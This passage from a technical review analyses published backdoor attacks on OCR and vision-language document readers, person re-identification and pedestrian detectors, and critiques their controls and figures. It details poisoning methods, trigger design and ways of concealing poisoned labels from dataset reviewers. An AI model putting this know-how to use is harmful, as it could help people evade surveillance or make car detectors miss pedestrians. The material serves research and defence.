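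With these citations corrected, Conti and colleagues' work looks more original than they claimed, but no earlier OCR backdoor supports their results.

### Scene text, handwriting and document-reading models

Few researchers have tested backdoors on other kinds of text. Hu's *BadSTR*, a dataset record from April 2025, presents a backdoor attack on scene text recognition, which reads text in photographs of places such as streets and shops. Hu states that no earlier study had done this. No published study appears to have tested a data-poisoning backdoor in a licence-plate or handwriting reader, although both convert an image into a string much as Calamari does.

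Most of the other work on these readers concerns evasion. *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tests TrOCR, a newer design, on 1,861 images of handwriting by 128 people. In *Towards Irreversible Attack*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) attack scene-text readers. They observe that earlier attacks changed only a few characters, which a dictionary or language model could easily correct. The same correction might repair a backdoor's damage to an ordinary word, but not to a licence plate or an invoice total. In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) alter document images so that two models, Donut and Pix2Struct, give false answers to questions about them. These models read documents without a separate OCR stage, so a filter has no intermediate text to clean.

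Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, are increasingly used for OCR. Researchers have planted many backdoors in them by poisoning data, but have rarely tested how well the backdoored models read text. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that poisons at most 5% of the training data, measures normal performance on image captions and general visual questions. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) comes closer to OCR because one of its four test datasets, TextVQA, consists of questions about text in photographs, although answering these is a much smaller task than transcribing a page. The paper describes poisoning 5% of the images used to fine-tune a "teacher" model, then tracking the backdoor in a "student" model trained from it. It also measures how often the backdoor activates without its trigger, a control that Conti and colleagues'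 experiment lacked.

The strongest results on documents come from editing a model's weights rather than poisoning its training data. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) edited two trained vision-language models, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, so that a barely visible trigger made them answer "1337" to any question about an image. PaliGemma did so every time on scanned documents, shop receipts and photographs containing text. Qwen2-VL did so on 96% of the documents, 78% of the receipts and all of the photographs. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed. The baseline rate should be close to zero, since "1337" is rarely a plausible answer.

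Qwen2-VL's failures were mostly on tall, narrow receipts, where the triggered model output a garbled version of "1337" and never the correct answer. Both this study and Conti and colleagues' experiment used digital test images, so neither shows what happens after printing and scanning.

Dabholkar and colleagues' attack requires access to the model itself, so their results matter most to someone downloading a document reader. The results give little indication of how much poisoned data it would take to plant the same behaviour. Shrinking the downloaded model to save memory does not reliably remove the backdoor. When PaliGemma's weights were stored with 4 bits each, the attack still succeeded 96% of the time. The same step stopped Qwen2-VL from producing "1337", but the trigger still spoiled every answer.

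## Person re-identification

The published evidence on backdoors in person re-identification comes from one group of researchers. In 2022, Sun and colleagues used an invisible code added to digital images as the trigger. *DiffPhysBA*, a later paper by four of the same researchers, used a trigger that a person could carry, a purple shoulder bag. Both attacks kept the right person out of the search results in most digital tests. The evidence that they can put a chosen person there instead is weaker, because the people in a gallery are normally absent from the training data.

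### People the model has never seen

A classifier trained on 751 people can only assign an image to one of those 751. Developers also train re-identification models with a label for each person, but after training they usually discard the part that outputs labels. They keep the part that produces feature vectors and use it to compare images of people who were not in the training data. Researchers call this an *open-set* problem.

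If an attacker relabels everyone in a yellow hat as person 37, the model learns to give hat wearers a feature vector close to person 37's. This moves their vectors away from those of their own pictures without the hat, so a search may miss the match. But person 37 isn't in the gallery, so the top results will show whoever resembles person 37, and the attacker can't choose who that is.

The open-set problem hinders impersonation much more than it hinders escaping a search. Sun and colleagues ran BadNets and four other attacks designed for classifiers against a re-identification model, but they could evaluate them only on escape because none of the five can target a person outside the training set.

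Defenders also face the open-set problem. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (2025), a paper on evasion attacks, describes defences for re-identification as relatively scarce and notes that they must work for people absent from the training data.

*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) uses "evasion attack" for any change to the input after training, and "evading attack" for any attack meant to avoid correct recognition. A backdoor can therefore be an evading attack without being an evasion attack. A search for "evasion" in re-identification will mostly return papers on attacks that do not alter the training data.

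Re-identification datasets contain few pictures of each person. Market-1501 has 12,936 training images of 751 people, or about 17 each. If an attacker poisoned 37.5% of the images and gave them all the same label, one person would have more than 4,800 pictures. Anyone who counted the images per person would notice. Sun and colleagues make this objection to classifier attacks in general, and it applies to any attack that needs a lot of poisoned data and has one target.

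Experiments on face recognition don't solve the open-set problem, although the task looks similar to re-identification. Sun and colleagues object that attacks on face recognition usually treat it as ordinary classification. Wenger and colleagues, for example, trained and tested on the same ten volunteers, so their results don't show that someone wearing a trigger could pass for a person the model had never seen.

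### A code hidden in the picture

Sun and colleagues' Dynamic Triggers Invisible Backdoor Attack (DT-IBA) produces a new trigger for each target from a single reference photograph, rather than using one fixed trigger.

One network turns the photograph into a 128-bit code. A second network hides the code in a picture of someone else by slightly changing pixels across the whole image, so the altered picture looks almost identical to the original. This second network comes from research on *steganography*, the practice of concealing messages inside other data, and a matching decoder can read the code back out.

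To poison the training set, the attacker hides one person's code in another person's picture, labels it as the first person, and repeats this for many pairs of people. In these pictures, the label matches the hidden code and not the visible person, so the model should learn a general rule that the code matters more than appearance. The rule should still apply when the attacker makes a code for someone new.

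Sun and colleagues tested the attack on Market-1501 and on DukeMTMC-reID, which has 36,411 images of 1,812 people. They attacked three re-identification methods (FastReID, BoT and AGW), each with a smaller and a larger network, and also tested MGN, PCB and HRNet. They poisoned between 36% and 39% of the training images in the main experiment.

The target appeared in the top ten results for 91.9% of triggered queries when 38.8% of Market-1501 was poisoned, and for 96.9% when 75% was poisoned. The attack was even better at keeping the correct person out of the top ten. On FastReID, that person remained there for only about 1% of triggered queries.

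The backdoored models still worked on ordinary queries. On Market-1501, Sun and colleagues' model put the right person in its top ten results for at least 96.7% of these queries at every poisoning rate they tried. Clean versions of BoT and AGW score about 99% in *DiffPhysBA*, so the loss is probably no more than two or three percentage points, which a customer would be unlikely to notice.

The code seems to be important. When Sun and colleagues added the reference photograph's features directly to the pixels, without compressing them into a code, the target appeared only 12.7% of the time, although the model still failed to identify the right person. Replacing the code with random noise also failed at this poisoning rate, so the model was not treating every altered picture as the target.

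#### How visible is the poisoning?

The attack is less stealthy than Sun and colleagues suggest. They emphasise that the trigger is nearly invisible and that spreading the poisoned samples across many people barely changes the number of pictures per person. But the labels are still wrong, so this is mis-annotated poisoning, and a reviewer could spot it by opening one person's folder and finding two different people in it, even without seeing the hidden code.

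Sun and colleagues write that they need to add only "a few images" to each target identity. If their 37.5% poisoning rate refers to Market-1501's 12,936 training images, they add about 4,850 images. They target half of the people in the training set, so each target gets around 13 wrong images alongside about 17 correct ones. Reviewers who only glance at single images could still miss the wrong ones, since the crops are small and many pedestrians look alike. They would be much less likely to miss them if they viewed each person's images side by side.

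The amount of poisoned data, 37.5% of the dataset, also limits who could carry out the attack. Someone who contributes only 1% of the data couldn't do it. The attack suits someone who publishes the whole dataset, and Sun and colleagues assume this kind of attacker.

### Does the gallery need the trigger too?

Whether the attack is practical depends on whether the attacker has to alter the gallery as well as the query. The paper isn't consistent about this, but its formal definition of success is clear. The right person's gallery pictures, which carry no trigger, should drop out of the top ten, and the other person's gallery picture, which carries the same trigger as the query, should enter it. Sun and colleagues describe the attack in use the same way, writing that the model retrieves "images of the same target ID with the trigger".

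Other passages imply that altering the query is enough. In the threat model, for instance, the network recognises any picture with a trigger as the target person. The scoring procedure doesn't settle the question, because it depends on whose pictures appear in the top ten, not on whether those pictures carry a trigger. The formula is the paper's most explicit statement, so the safest reading is that the 91.9% success rate depends on triggers in the gallery. Sun and colleagues report no separate test with an untouched gallery.

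Such a test might partly succeed. In training, the poisoned pictures share a label with the target's ordinary pictures, so the model learns to represent the two similarly. To do the same for a stranger, the model would have to infer from the code roughly what that stranger looks like. A code learned from people's appearance might carry enough information for this. But Sun and colleagues also mention using MD5, a standard function that scrambles data into 128 bits. Two photographs of the same person would then produce unrelated codes, and each code would contain no usable information about appearance, so it could only match an identical code.

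An example shows what difference the gallery makes. The operator is looking for Anna, and the attacker wants the system to return Ben. The gallery has five pictures, and the operator looks at the top two results. The table gives invented similarity scores between the query and each gallery picture, with the rank in brackets. The middle column assumes the model can only match one code with another.

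| Gallery picture | Ordinary query | Trigger in query only | Same trigger in query and Ben's picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, second camera | 0.91 (1st) | 0.22 (4th) | 0.22 (4th) |
| Anna, third camera | 0.86 (2nd) | 0.19 (5th) | 0.19 (5th) |
| Ben | 0.35 (5th) | 0.27 (3rd) | 0.93 (1st) |
| Carla | 0.44 (3rd) | 0.31 (1st) | 0.31 (2nd) |
| Dan | 0.38 (4th) | 0.29 (2nd) | 0.29 (3rd) |

If only the query carries the trigger, Anna drops out of the top two, but the operator sees Carla and Dan instead of Ben. The low scores might also make the operator suspicious, if the software displays them. If Ben's picture also carries the trigger, he ranks first, with a score as high as a genuine match would get.

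In both attacks, Anna's rank-2 accuracy is zero and her average precision falls from 100% to 32.5%, so neither measure can be used to tell whether the attacker needs access to the gallery. Only the impersonation score differs, which is why researchers have to state exactly which gallery pictures they altered.

To hide Anna, a real attacker has to interfere with the camera's video stream, the stored footage or the operator's software before the model processes the query. To pass her off as Ben, the attacker also has to change Ben's picture in the gallery, which a surveillance system normally fills from its own cameras. The attack is more plausible in a system that accepts photographs from the public or partner organisations, because the attacker could submit a picture of Ben with the code in it.

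### Why nobody can wear the hidden code

Sun and colleagues' trigger can't be expected to work when printed on a shirt, because the hidden pattern covers the whole picture, including the pavement and the wall behind the person. The network also calculates the pattern separately for each picture, so the right pixel changes for one video frame are wrong for the next, after the person and background have moved.

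The changes are also small. Market-1501 images are only 128 pixels high and 64 pixels wide. Motion blur, video compression or different lighting would probably erase a change too faint to see on screen.

Sun and colleagues tested only digital images, so their success rates don't apply to someone walking past a camera. The steganography network they adapted, StegaStamp, was originally a way to hide web links in printed photographs for a phone to read, so hidden codes can survive being photographed under some conditions. But a phone user points the camera at a flat print that fills much of the frame, while a surveillance camera records a moving person from several metres away, with folds in their clothes and an arm across their chest.

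### A purple shoulder bag

The attack in *DiffPhysBA* avoids this problem by using a visible object. The attacker adds a bag to digital training pictures, so nobody has to photograph hundreds of people with one. The attacker later carries a real bag, so nobody needs access to the camera system once it is running.

To add the bag, software first estimates the person's pose and marks the area between shoulder and wrist, where a shoulder bag would hang. An image generator then fills in that area, guided by a picture of the bag and a short description. General-purpose generators tend to produce bags that look pasted onto these small, blurry crops, so the researchers use an existing re-identification model to steer the generator and keep the result looking like the same pedestrian in the same kind of picture.

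This steering seems to help. On one model, PCB, the attack's success rate with real bags was 43.8% when a bag was pasted into the training pictures, 57.9% when the bag was generated without steering, and 69.4% with the full method. The improvement of 25.6 percentage points reported in the abstract is the difference between the full method and pasting on this one model.

#### Digital results

The researchers poisoned 20% of the training images in Market-1501 and in MSMT17, a larger collection with 126,441 images of 4,101 people. They trained six models on each dataset. Success again means the target appeared in the top ten.

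With generated bags in the test pictures, the attack's success rate ranged from 95.7% to 96.8% on Market-1501 and from 87.2% to 94.1% on MSMT17. The backdoored Market-1501 models failed to find the right person in at least 93% of searches. Clean models shown the same bags failed in 3% to 9% of searches, so the backdoor caused nearly all of these failures.

The loss of clean accuracy varied a lot. On Market-1501 it was less than three percentage points for every model. On MSMT17, AGW fell from 84.2% to 67.3% and HRNet from 72.4% to 52.6%. A backdoor is meant to go unnoticed, but a developer who compared those two models with published results would probably suspect a problem.

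The researchers also tried hats and shoes as triggers on Market-1501, with success rates of 91.2% and 94.4%. They tested these only digitally and chose the bag because it blended into the pictures better.

#### Results with real bags

The physical test used 2,478 images of 141 volunteers, taken indoors and outdoors, with and without a purple shoulder bag. The main text doesn't give the number of cameras. Many of the reported percentages match whole numbers out of 268, so there were probably about 268 queries, or roughly two for each volunteer.

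The next table shows the results, in percentages, for models trained on Market-1501. Both the clean and the backdoored models searched for volunteers with the bag.

| Model | Clean: right person missing from top ten | Backdoored: right person missing from top ten | Backdoored: target in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 38.8 | 92.5 | 94.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 47.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |
| AGW | 84.8 | 93.6 | 82.3 |
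| BoT | 81.0 | 93.0 | 84.1 |
| PCB | 47.6 | 85.8 | 69.4 |
| HRNet | 46.6 | 83.4 | 82.5 |

Clean AGW and BoT models already failed to find the bag carrier in more than 80% of searches. The backdoor raised their failure rates by only about 9 and 12 percentage points, so their results are weak evidence of whether a bag helps someone escape a search. Swin provides much better evidence, because its failure rate rose from 39% to 93%.

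The bag usually had a clear effect on the MSMT17 models, but BoT was an exception. Its clean version missed the right person in 53.4% of searches and its backdoored version in 56.5%, but the target appeared in the top ten 69.4% of the time. At least 12.9% of searches must therefore have returned both people, and the scoring counts those as successful impersonations.

In the physical tests, only two of the twelve success rates are above 90%, although the abstract claims rates that high for both the digital and the physical tests. The twelve average about 83%, which is still high for a trigger that appeared only in generated images during training.

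Some of the reported figures also contain errors. For MSMT17, the clean Swin and ConvNeXt models have identical scores on generated bags to two decimal places, and so do the clean AGW and BoT models on real bags. One backdoored model has a reported mean average precision of 86.2% and a rank-10 accuracy of 24.7%, which is impossible. The correct mean average precision is probably 8.6%. These errors don't change the overall pattern of results, but small differences between models deserve little weight.

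#### Missing controls

*DiffPhysBA* doesn't report how often a clean model puts the target in the top ten. If the gallery had the same number of pictures of each of the 141 volunteers, ten random pictures would include a given person about 7% of the time. The clean model's rate could be higher if the target looks like many of the volunteers, or carries a similar bag in the gallery pictures.

The researchers had photographs of the volunteers without the bag, but the main text gives no search results for them. Such results would show whether the clean AGW model failed because of the bag or because the places and cameras were unfamiliar. The researchers attribute the clean Swin model's poor score to the change of setting. They also did not test a purple rucksack or a red shoulder bag. Purple shoulder bags are common enough that innocent people will carry them, and if the backdoor responds to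 anything similar, the system could repeatedly report the target in places where the target has never been.

A test with computer-generated people comes closest to removing the effect of the setting. The researchers trained two models, Swin and PCB, on the virtual pedestrians in ClonedPerson and rendered 50 characters in street scenes with and without a purple bag. The bag barely helped the characters escape a search. The clean Swin model ranked the right character in the top ten in 89.8% of triggered searches, compared with 86.3% for the backdoored one. The figures for PCB were 91.2% and 86.8%.

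The target appeared in the top ten for 56.0% of the searches with Swin and 66.4% with PCB. But in at least 42% of the Swin searches, the right character also appeared there. Swin's mean average precision fell by less than one point, so the right character's pictures probably still ranked above the target's, in which case an operator would have picked the right character. The attack was much weaker here than with real volunteers. The rendered bag may have looked less like the generated one than the real bag did, or the backdoor may only work on a model that already performs poorly.

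#### Who is the target?

One purple bag can't specify which of several people the model should return. For the bag to make the model return Ben, the poisoned samples must have carried Ben's label, and Ben must also be in the gallery. This conflicts with the open-set condition, which *DiffPhysBA* also states, that no one in the test set appears in the training set. The main text doesn't explain how the target came to be in both the training set and the gallery. Most likely, the researchers chose one person from the training set and added that person's pictures to the gallery.

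If so, the attack fixes the target in advance and so avoids the open-set problem that DT-IBA addresses. That may be enough for an attacker who wants to frame one particular person, since a dataset publisher could include pictures of the victim. It wouldn't help someone who decides after training whom to impersonate.

Using a single target also brings back the problem of too many images of one person. Poisoning 20% of Market-1501 means altering about 2,600 images. If they all carried the target's label, that person would have about 150 times as many images as anyone else. The main text doesn't describe how the researchers distributed the labels, so an assessor can't tell whether counting the images per person would have exposed the attack.

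#### Carrying the bag all day

The formal definition in *DiffPhysBA* puts the bag in the query and leaves it out of the gallery. But a person who carries a bag past five cameras will have it in all five pictures. If the backdoor gives every bag carrier a feature vector close to Ben's, the vectors for all of Anna's pictures with the bag will also be close to each other. A search from one of those pictures should find the others, perhaps along with pictures of Ben.

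To escape a search, Anna would have to carry the bag past some cameras and put it away before she reached others, because the backdoored model should treat two pictures with the same trigger as the same person. Sun and colleagues state this principle for their hidden code, but nobody has published a test of whether Anna would need to put the bag away. A physical test should therefore include searches in which the person carries the bag in both the query and the gallery.

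### Changed clothes, infrared, text and federated training

No published study appears to have tested a data-poisoning backdoor in four newer kinds of re-identification: recognising people who have changed clothes, matching infrared images with ordinary ones, searching by written description, and using models that several organisations train together. Most security research on these four concerns evasion attacks. Their designs also differ in ways that would affect a backdoor.

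Ordinary re-identification assumes that people keep the same clothes on, which is reasonable for a search covering an hour but not a week. Someone who wants to evade such a system may only need to change their coat, so a backdoor adds little. A backdoor would be more useful against a model designed to recognise people after they change clothes. Developers train these models to rely less on clothing, which might also make them ignore a bag used as the trigger. But if the bag reliably predicts the label in the poisoned samples, the model can still reduce its training loss by relying on it.

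**Infrared cameras.** Many surveillance systems switch to infrared at night. As Gong, Zhong and colleagues point out, infrared images are typically greyscale, so a backdoor that depends on the colour purple may not work after dark. An attacker would need an object with a distinctive shape, or one that stands out in both colour and infrared images. Gong and colleagues study evasion attacks, as do two other papers. *Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks and Ranking Disruption for Visible-Infrared Person Re-Identification* notes a lack of security research on these systems, and *Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification* (2025) covers several types of image with one attack.

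**Text search.** Some systems let an operator type a description, such as "man in a grey jacket with a red umbrella", and rank the gallery by how well each picture fits. *R^2TUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues) presents an evasion attack on these models and describes their robustness as largely unexplored. The closest backdoor research concerns CLIP, a widely used type of model that learns to match images with captions. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao et al. (2025) poisoned the training text of such models and report that the backdoor put the intended result first in up to 98.7% of cases.

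That result comes from general image and text data, not pedestrian searches, but it suggests that the trigger could be a phrase instead of an object. The person in the picture would not have to wear a trigger object, but the operator would have to type the phrase. An attacker would probably choose words that are common in real searches, at the risk of triggering the backdoor too often.

**Federated training.** In *federated learning*, several organisations train one model without sharing their data. Each trains on its own images and sends only the changes in the model's weights to a central server. This is useful for re-identification because a railway company and a shopping centre, for example, may have legal reasons not to exchange pictures of their visitors. However, no one can inspect all the training images.

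*A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (2023) describes backdoors planted by a single malicious participant and attacks that split one trigger among several. A participant in a re-identification project could poison its own pictures and labels in the same way, and the others could not open and compare its image folders. However, it would supply only part of the training data, while the two published attacks needed 20% and about 37.5% of all images. Nobody has shown whether a smaller share would be enough, or whether combining the participants' updates would weaken the backdoor.

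## Pedestrian detection

The most convincing physical backdoor against pedestrian detection uses a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it, which cost about $3.50. In short videos, detectors trained on poisoned images failed to draw a box round the wearer in nearly every frame the researchers counted. Attackers who only edit a trigger into stored pictures have had much less success when a real object has to activate the backdoor. The detailed results for people come from general object detectors that have a "person" class among 20 or 80 others, so they may not carry over unchanged to a pedestrian detector built for use in cars.

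### How a detector arrives at one box per person

A detector generates far more candidate boxes than it reports. YOLOv5, a common detector, generates about 25,000 for an image 640 pixels square. Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023) found in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* that more than 99% of YOLOv5's "person" candidates had a confidence of 0.1 or less. The surrounding software discards these candidates.

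Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same person, so the detector applies *non-maximum suppression*. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, removes any others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the boxes that are left. If three heavily overlapping boxes on one pedestrian have confidences of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60, only the first remains. If an attacker suppressed only that box, the 0.85 box would take its place and the pedestrian would still be detected. Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) give this as the reason hiding a person is harder than changing an object's class in *Dangerous Cloaking*, the T-shirt study.

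During training, candidate boxes that overlap an annotated box closely enough count as positive examples, and most of the rest count as background. A common penalty is −ln(p) for a positive candidate and −ln(1 − p) for a background one, where p is the model's confidence that the box contains an object. Suppose the model gives a box around a pedestrian a confidence of 0.9. The penalty is 0.11 if the annotation includes that person's box, but if someone has deleted it, the penalty rises to 2.30 and training pushes the confidence down.

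Deleting one person's box makes little difference, because thousands of other people in the data still have theirs. But if the people without boxes all wear the same shirt, the model can avoid the penalty for detecting them by treating the shirt as a sign of background, while still detecting everyone else.

This method works best on *one-stage* detectors such as the YOLO series and CenterNet, which predict positions and classes in a single pass. Faster R-CNN is a *two-stage* detector. Its first stage proposes regions that may contain an object, and its second stage classifies them and adjusts their edges. The first stage trains on only about 256 candidate regions per image and picks the background ones at random. A 600-by-600-pixel image has roughly 12,000 candidates, so if 50 of them cover the unboxed person, about one of those 50 will be sampled. With the same poisoning method, Ma and colleagues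 hid the wearer from Faster R-CNN in an average of 14% of frames, compared with 98% or 99% for three one-stage detectors.

Chan and colleagues hid 67% and 80% of people from Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, on two datasets by changing only the data. Ma and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that data poisoning alone cannot plant this backdoor in a two-stage detector. However, they poisoned less than 4% of the images, while Chan and colleagues poisoned 20%. Ma and colleagues reached 94% by also altering the training procedure, which only an attacker who runs the training can do.

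Faster R-CNN's sampling makes a different attack easier, one that relabels people in the training images as another object. In *TransCAB*, poisoning 20 of 14,041 images made Faster R-CNN label a person wearing the shirt as a dining table about 93% of the time. YOLOv4 and CenterNet needed more poisoned images. A relabelled person still has a box and therefore counts as a positive example, and Faster R-CNN trains on a more even mix of positive and background examples than the one-stage detectors do.

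### Missing boxes as cover

Annotators also miss people, especially those who are small, far away or half hidden. A missing box is therefore less suspicious than a bus labelled "person". Ma and colleagues suggest that a dataset's owner might tolerate a few poisoned samples as ordinary noise, but they don't measure how common accidental errors are.

Anyone who looked at several of the paper's own poisoned images would probably not mistake the missing boxes for accidental labelling errors. Only the person in the blue shirt has no box, whereas accidental omissions should have little to do with clothing colour. A reviewer can therefore learn more by checking what the unboxed people have in common than by counting them.

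A reviewer checking the training set first has to come across a poisoned image. Ma and colleagues added about 550 to a training set of 14,041, so a random sample of 100 images would have a 98% chance of including at least one. If only 20 images in a set of that size were poisoned, the chance would fall to 13%, and the reviewer would have to open about 1,950 images for a 95% chance of finding one.

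In some driving datasets, including KITTI and CityPersons, annotators can also mark areas that training should ignore, such as a distant crowd. If the training software applies these marks, a person in such an area does not count as background, so an attacker who wants the model to learn that a person is background has to leave that person unmarked.

### BadDet's four attacks on the person class

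Chan and colleagues used "person" as the target class in all their main experiments. Their trigger was a small, half-transparent chessboard pattern, and they changed the annotations in four ways:

- To invent a person, they put the trigger at a random place in the image and drew a "person" box round it.
- To turn one object into a person, they put a trigger on the object and changed its class, leaving its box where it was. In training, they did this to every object in the image that was not already a person.
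- To turn every object into a person with a single trigger, they put the trigger in the corner of the image and changed all the classes.
- To make a person vanish, they put a trigger on each person in the image and deleted all the "person" boxes.

The experiments used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, trained on COCO and on PASCAL VOC, a standard dataset with 20 object classes. The table gives the attack success rates as percentages.

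| Effect | Images poisoned | Trigger size in pixels | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented person | 10% | 9 × 9 | 98.1 | 95.4 | 98.3 | 95.8 |
| One object becomes a person | 30% | 29 × 29 | 88.2 | 62.8 | 75.7 | 59.4 |
| All objects become people | 30% | 49 × 49 | 61.5 | 47.4 | 75.7 | 48.5 |
| Person vanishes | 20% | 29 × 29 | 67.3 | 80.0 | 55.3 | 57.4 |

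Inventing a person was by far the easiest, although this attack used the smallest trigger and the fewest poisoned images. The model only has to recognise the chessboard. To make someone vanish, the trigger has to override everything else that looks like a person, as Chan and colleagues point out. (The two identical scores of 75.7% are suspicious. Their text states that the single-trigger attack was weaker on every detector and dataset, so one of the scores is probably a copying error.)

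Lowering the confidence threshold would recover few of the people the detector missed because of the trigger. Their boxes averaged more than 0.75 confidence without the trigger and less than 0.22 with it, and over 80% fell below 0.15. A threshold low enough to recover those boxes would also admit a great many false ones.

The vanishing attack seems to need many examples. When Chan and colleagues tried to hide sheep, which are much rarer than people in VOC, they poisoned only 1% of the images, and the attack succeeded 37% of the time. The trigger's position mattered much less. Moving it from the corner of the person's box to a random place inside left the success rate for hiding people almost unchanged, at 68%.

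Only two of the four backdoors that Chan and colleagues tested survived fine-tuning on clean data, although they claim that it cannot remove any of them. The two that survived are the ones that matter most for pedestrian detection. After Chan and colleagues fine-tuned the COCO detectors on clean VOC images, the trigger still made the detectors report nonexistent people 92% to 94% of the time and miss 51% to 63% of real people. The success rates of the two attacks that change an object's class fell to between 14% and 18%.

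### A T-shirt as the trigger

All of those triggers were digital. Ma and colleagues bought their T-shirts online and filmed people wearing them, so both the training pictures and the test videos show real clothes. The backdoor was meant to respond only to a blue shirt with the bear on it. In the tests, the detectors still found volunteers who wore the same shirt in other colours, including colours missing from the poisoned images.

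The next table shows how often the wearer vanished, in percentages of frames.

| Scene | Distance in metres | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 1–2 | 90.5 | 94.7 | 100 |
| Corridor | 0–5 | 98.1 | 100 | 91.4 |
| Camera moving round the wearer | 0–1 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Open space outdoors | 0–7 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 98.4 |
| Car-park entrance | 0–8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Busy basketball court | 1–10 | 100 | 99.1 | 100 |

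The attack also succeeded in every frame of two videos shot in a crowded indoor space, where the bystanders did not know about the experiment. These results are much better than those of the printed evasion patches that Ma and colleagues list for comparison, which hid people between 17% and 64% of the time. The tests used different videos and detectors, so the size of the gap means little, but a backdoor does have an advantage because the attacker can train the model on the shirt in many poses and lighting conditions.

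The percentages make the attack look more effective than it was, partly because the averages leave out a video of three people walking away from the camera. The bear was only on the front of the shirt, so a person who turned round became visible to the detectors, which found all three people. Ma and colleagues excluded the video because it was not strictly an attack.

They seem to have left out similar frames elsewhere. One video starts behind the wearer and moves round to the front, and they write that the detectors found the wearer whenever the bear was out of sight. Yet the attack's success rate for that video is 100% on two of the detectors, which is possible only if they did not count the frames without a visible bear. The figures therefore measure how well the attack works when the trigger is in view, and don't apply to a driver who comes up behind a pedestrian.

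Second, they improved the attack after early tests. With the first 502 poisoned images, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in an average of 86% of frames, but in only 58% in one basketball-court video. They then added 50 images with poor light and longer distances, and the average rose to 98%. Both averages come from the same videos, so the 98% may partly reflect tuning to those scenes. The 86% is probably a better estimate of how well the attack would work in a place the attacker had not prepared for.

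The evidence is also weaker than the number of frames suggests. Ma and colleagues shot about 11,800 frames at 60 frames per second, so a 12-second walk supplies 720 nearly identical pictures. In effect, they ran 19 short trials, which is enough to show that the backdoor works with real clothes but not to tell whether its true success rate is 90% or 99%.

The backdoor also partly survived fine-tuning for new classes. Ma and colleagues added elephants and stop signs to the classes of a backdoored CenterNet and fine-tuned it on clean images. The detector still missed the person wearing the trigger in 79% of frames, compared with 99% before fine-tuning.

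### Hiding the missing box from a reviewer

Ma and colleagues assumed an attacker who trains the model for the victim. In the later *TransCAB*, several of the same researchers instead assumed an attacker who supplies only images and annotations that look correct. They used the image-scaling method that Han and colleagues applied to lane detection, so the person wearing the shirt appears only after the training software shrinks the image, and has no bounding box.

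With 20 such images in a training set of 14,041 (0.14%), YOLOv4 failed to detect the wearer in 59% to 94% of frames, depending on which 20 images the researchers used. In the set that produced the 59% result, more people had their backs to the camera, so fewer images showed the bear clearly. Three sets that the researchers describe as better chosen averaged 90% to 94%, although results for single videos ranged from 52% to 100%. One of the three averaged 94.26%, exactly the same as the best random set, and may be the same set. If so, only two sets test the researchers' rule for choosing images.

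The poisoned images came from six scenes, and the test videos also show six types of scene. The detectors may therefore have learned the shirt in the same places where the researchers tested it. That would help explain why 20 images were enough, whereas Chan and colleagues needed thousands.

The abstract's claim of more than 90% success on four detectors with 0.14% of the data poisoned is too strong. The 20 images prepared for YOLOv4 gave the attack an 86% success rate on YOLOv3 but only 36% on CenterNet. On CenterNet, the attack's success rate was 74% to 84% with 0.2% of the data poisoned, and reaching 98% took 0.5%, about 70 images. For Faster R-CNN, the paper reports only the attack that changes the wearer's class. Even so, 70 images is very few for a data supplier to poison, and the supplier could still expect the attack to work well without knowing which one-stage detector the customer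 will use.

As in lane detection, the supplier has to know what size the software shrinks each image to. The researchers suggest preparing separate images for each common size, which for YOLOv4 would mean about 60 images instead of 20.

### How distance changes the trigger

In images from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a logo 30 cm wide is 30 pixels wide at 10 metres and 10 pixels wide at 30 metres. An attacker who edits the same 29-pixel patch onto every pedestrian therefore teaches the model a logo that is much larger relative to distant people than to near ones, which doesn't happen with real logos of a fixed size.

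Qian and colleagues attacked YOLOv5 on COCO, using a picture of a human face as the trigger and scaling it to the size of each person's bounding box. At a poisoning rate of 10%, counted in boxes instead of images, the detector missed 86% of people with the trigger. With triggers of a fixed size, it missed between 31% and 50%.

Qian and colleagues also report that BadDet managed only 20% under the same conditions, but their version of BadDet seems to have barely worked. A detector with no backdoor had an average precision of 60.5% for people with the face pasted on them, down from about 75% without the face. The BadDet detector scored 58.5%, only two points lower, so most of its apparent success probably came from the face covering part of the person. Their own detector fell to 22.6%, which is clear evidence of a backdoor.

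They then rendered people in printed T-shirts in a virtual world, where they could control distance and angle exactly. For these tests they also changed the training procedure. They calculated which pixel changes made the trigger hardest for the detector to recognise, then trained the detector to respond to the altered trigger as well. The table gives the percentage of people the detectors missed. All the figures are multiples of 1/24, so each probably comes from 24 images.

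| Detector | 2 metres | 7 metres | 12 metres | Facing the camera | Turned 30° | Turned 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier type of backdoor | 92 | 17 | 13 | 92 | 21 | 4 |
| Qian and colleagues' backdoor | 100 | 83 | 79 | 100 | 75 | 29 |

The camera's angle affected the backdoor more than the distance did. At 60°, where the camera captures the print from the side, the improved backdoor failed in more than two-thirds of cases.

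In nine real videos from a corridor and a rooftop, the backdoored detector missed people wearing the printed T-shirt in 36% to 78% of frames, about 60% on average. Qian and colleagues also ran a detector without a backdoor on the same videos, and it missed the wearer in no more than about 5% of frames. This control makes the result easier to trust than many larger claims. But the attacker in this case runs the training, so the result doesn't show that someone who only supplies data could do the same. The 86% from the digital test may also depend on the altered training, because the same figure appears in a later comparison of training settings.

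### Do digitally planted triggers work on real objects?

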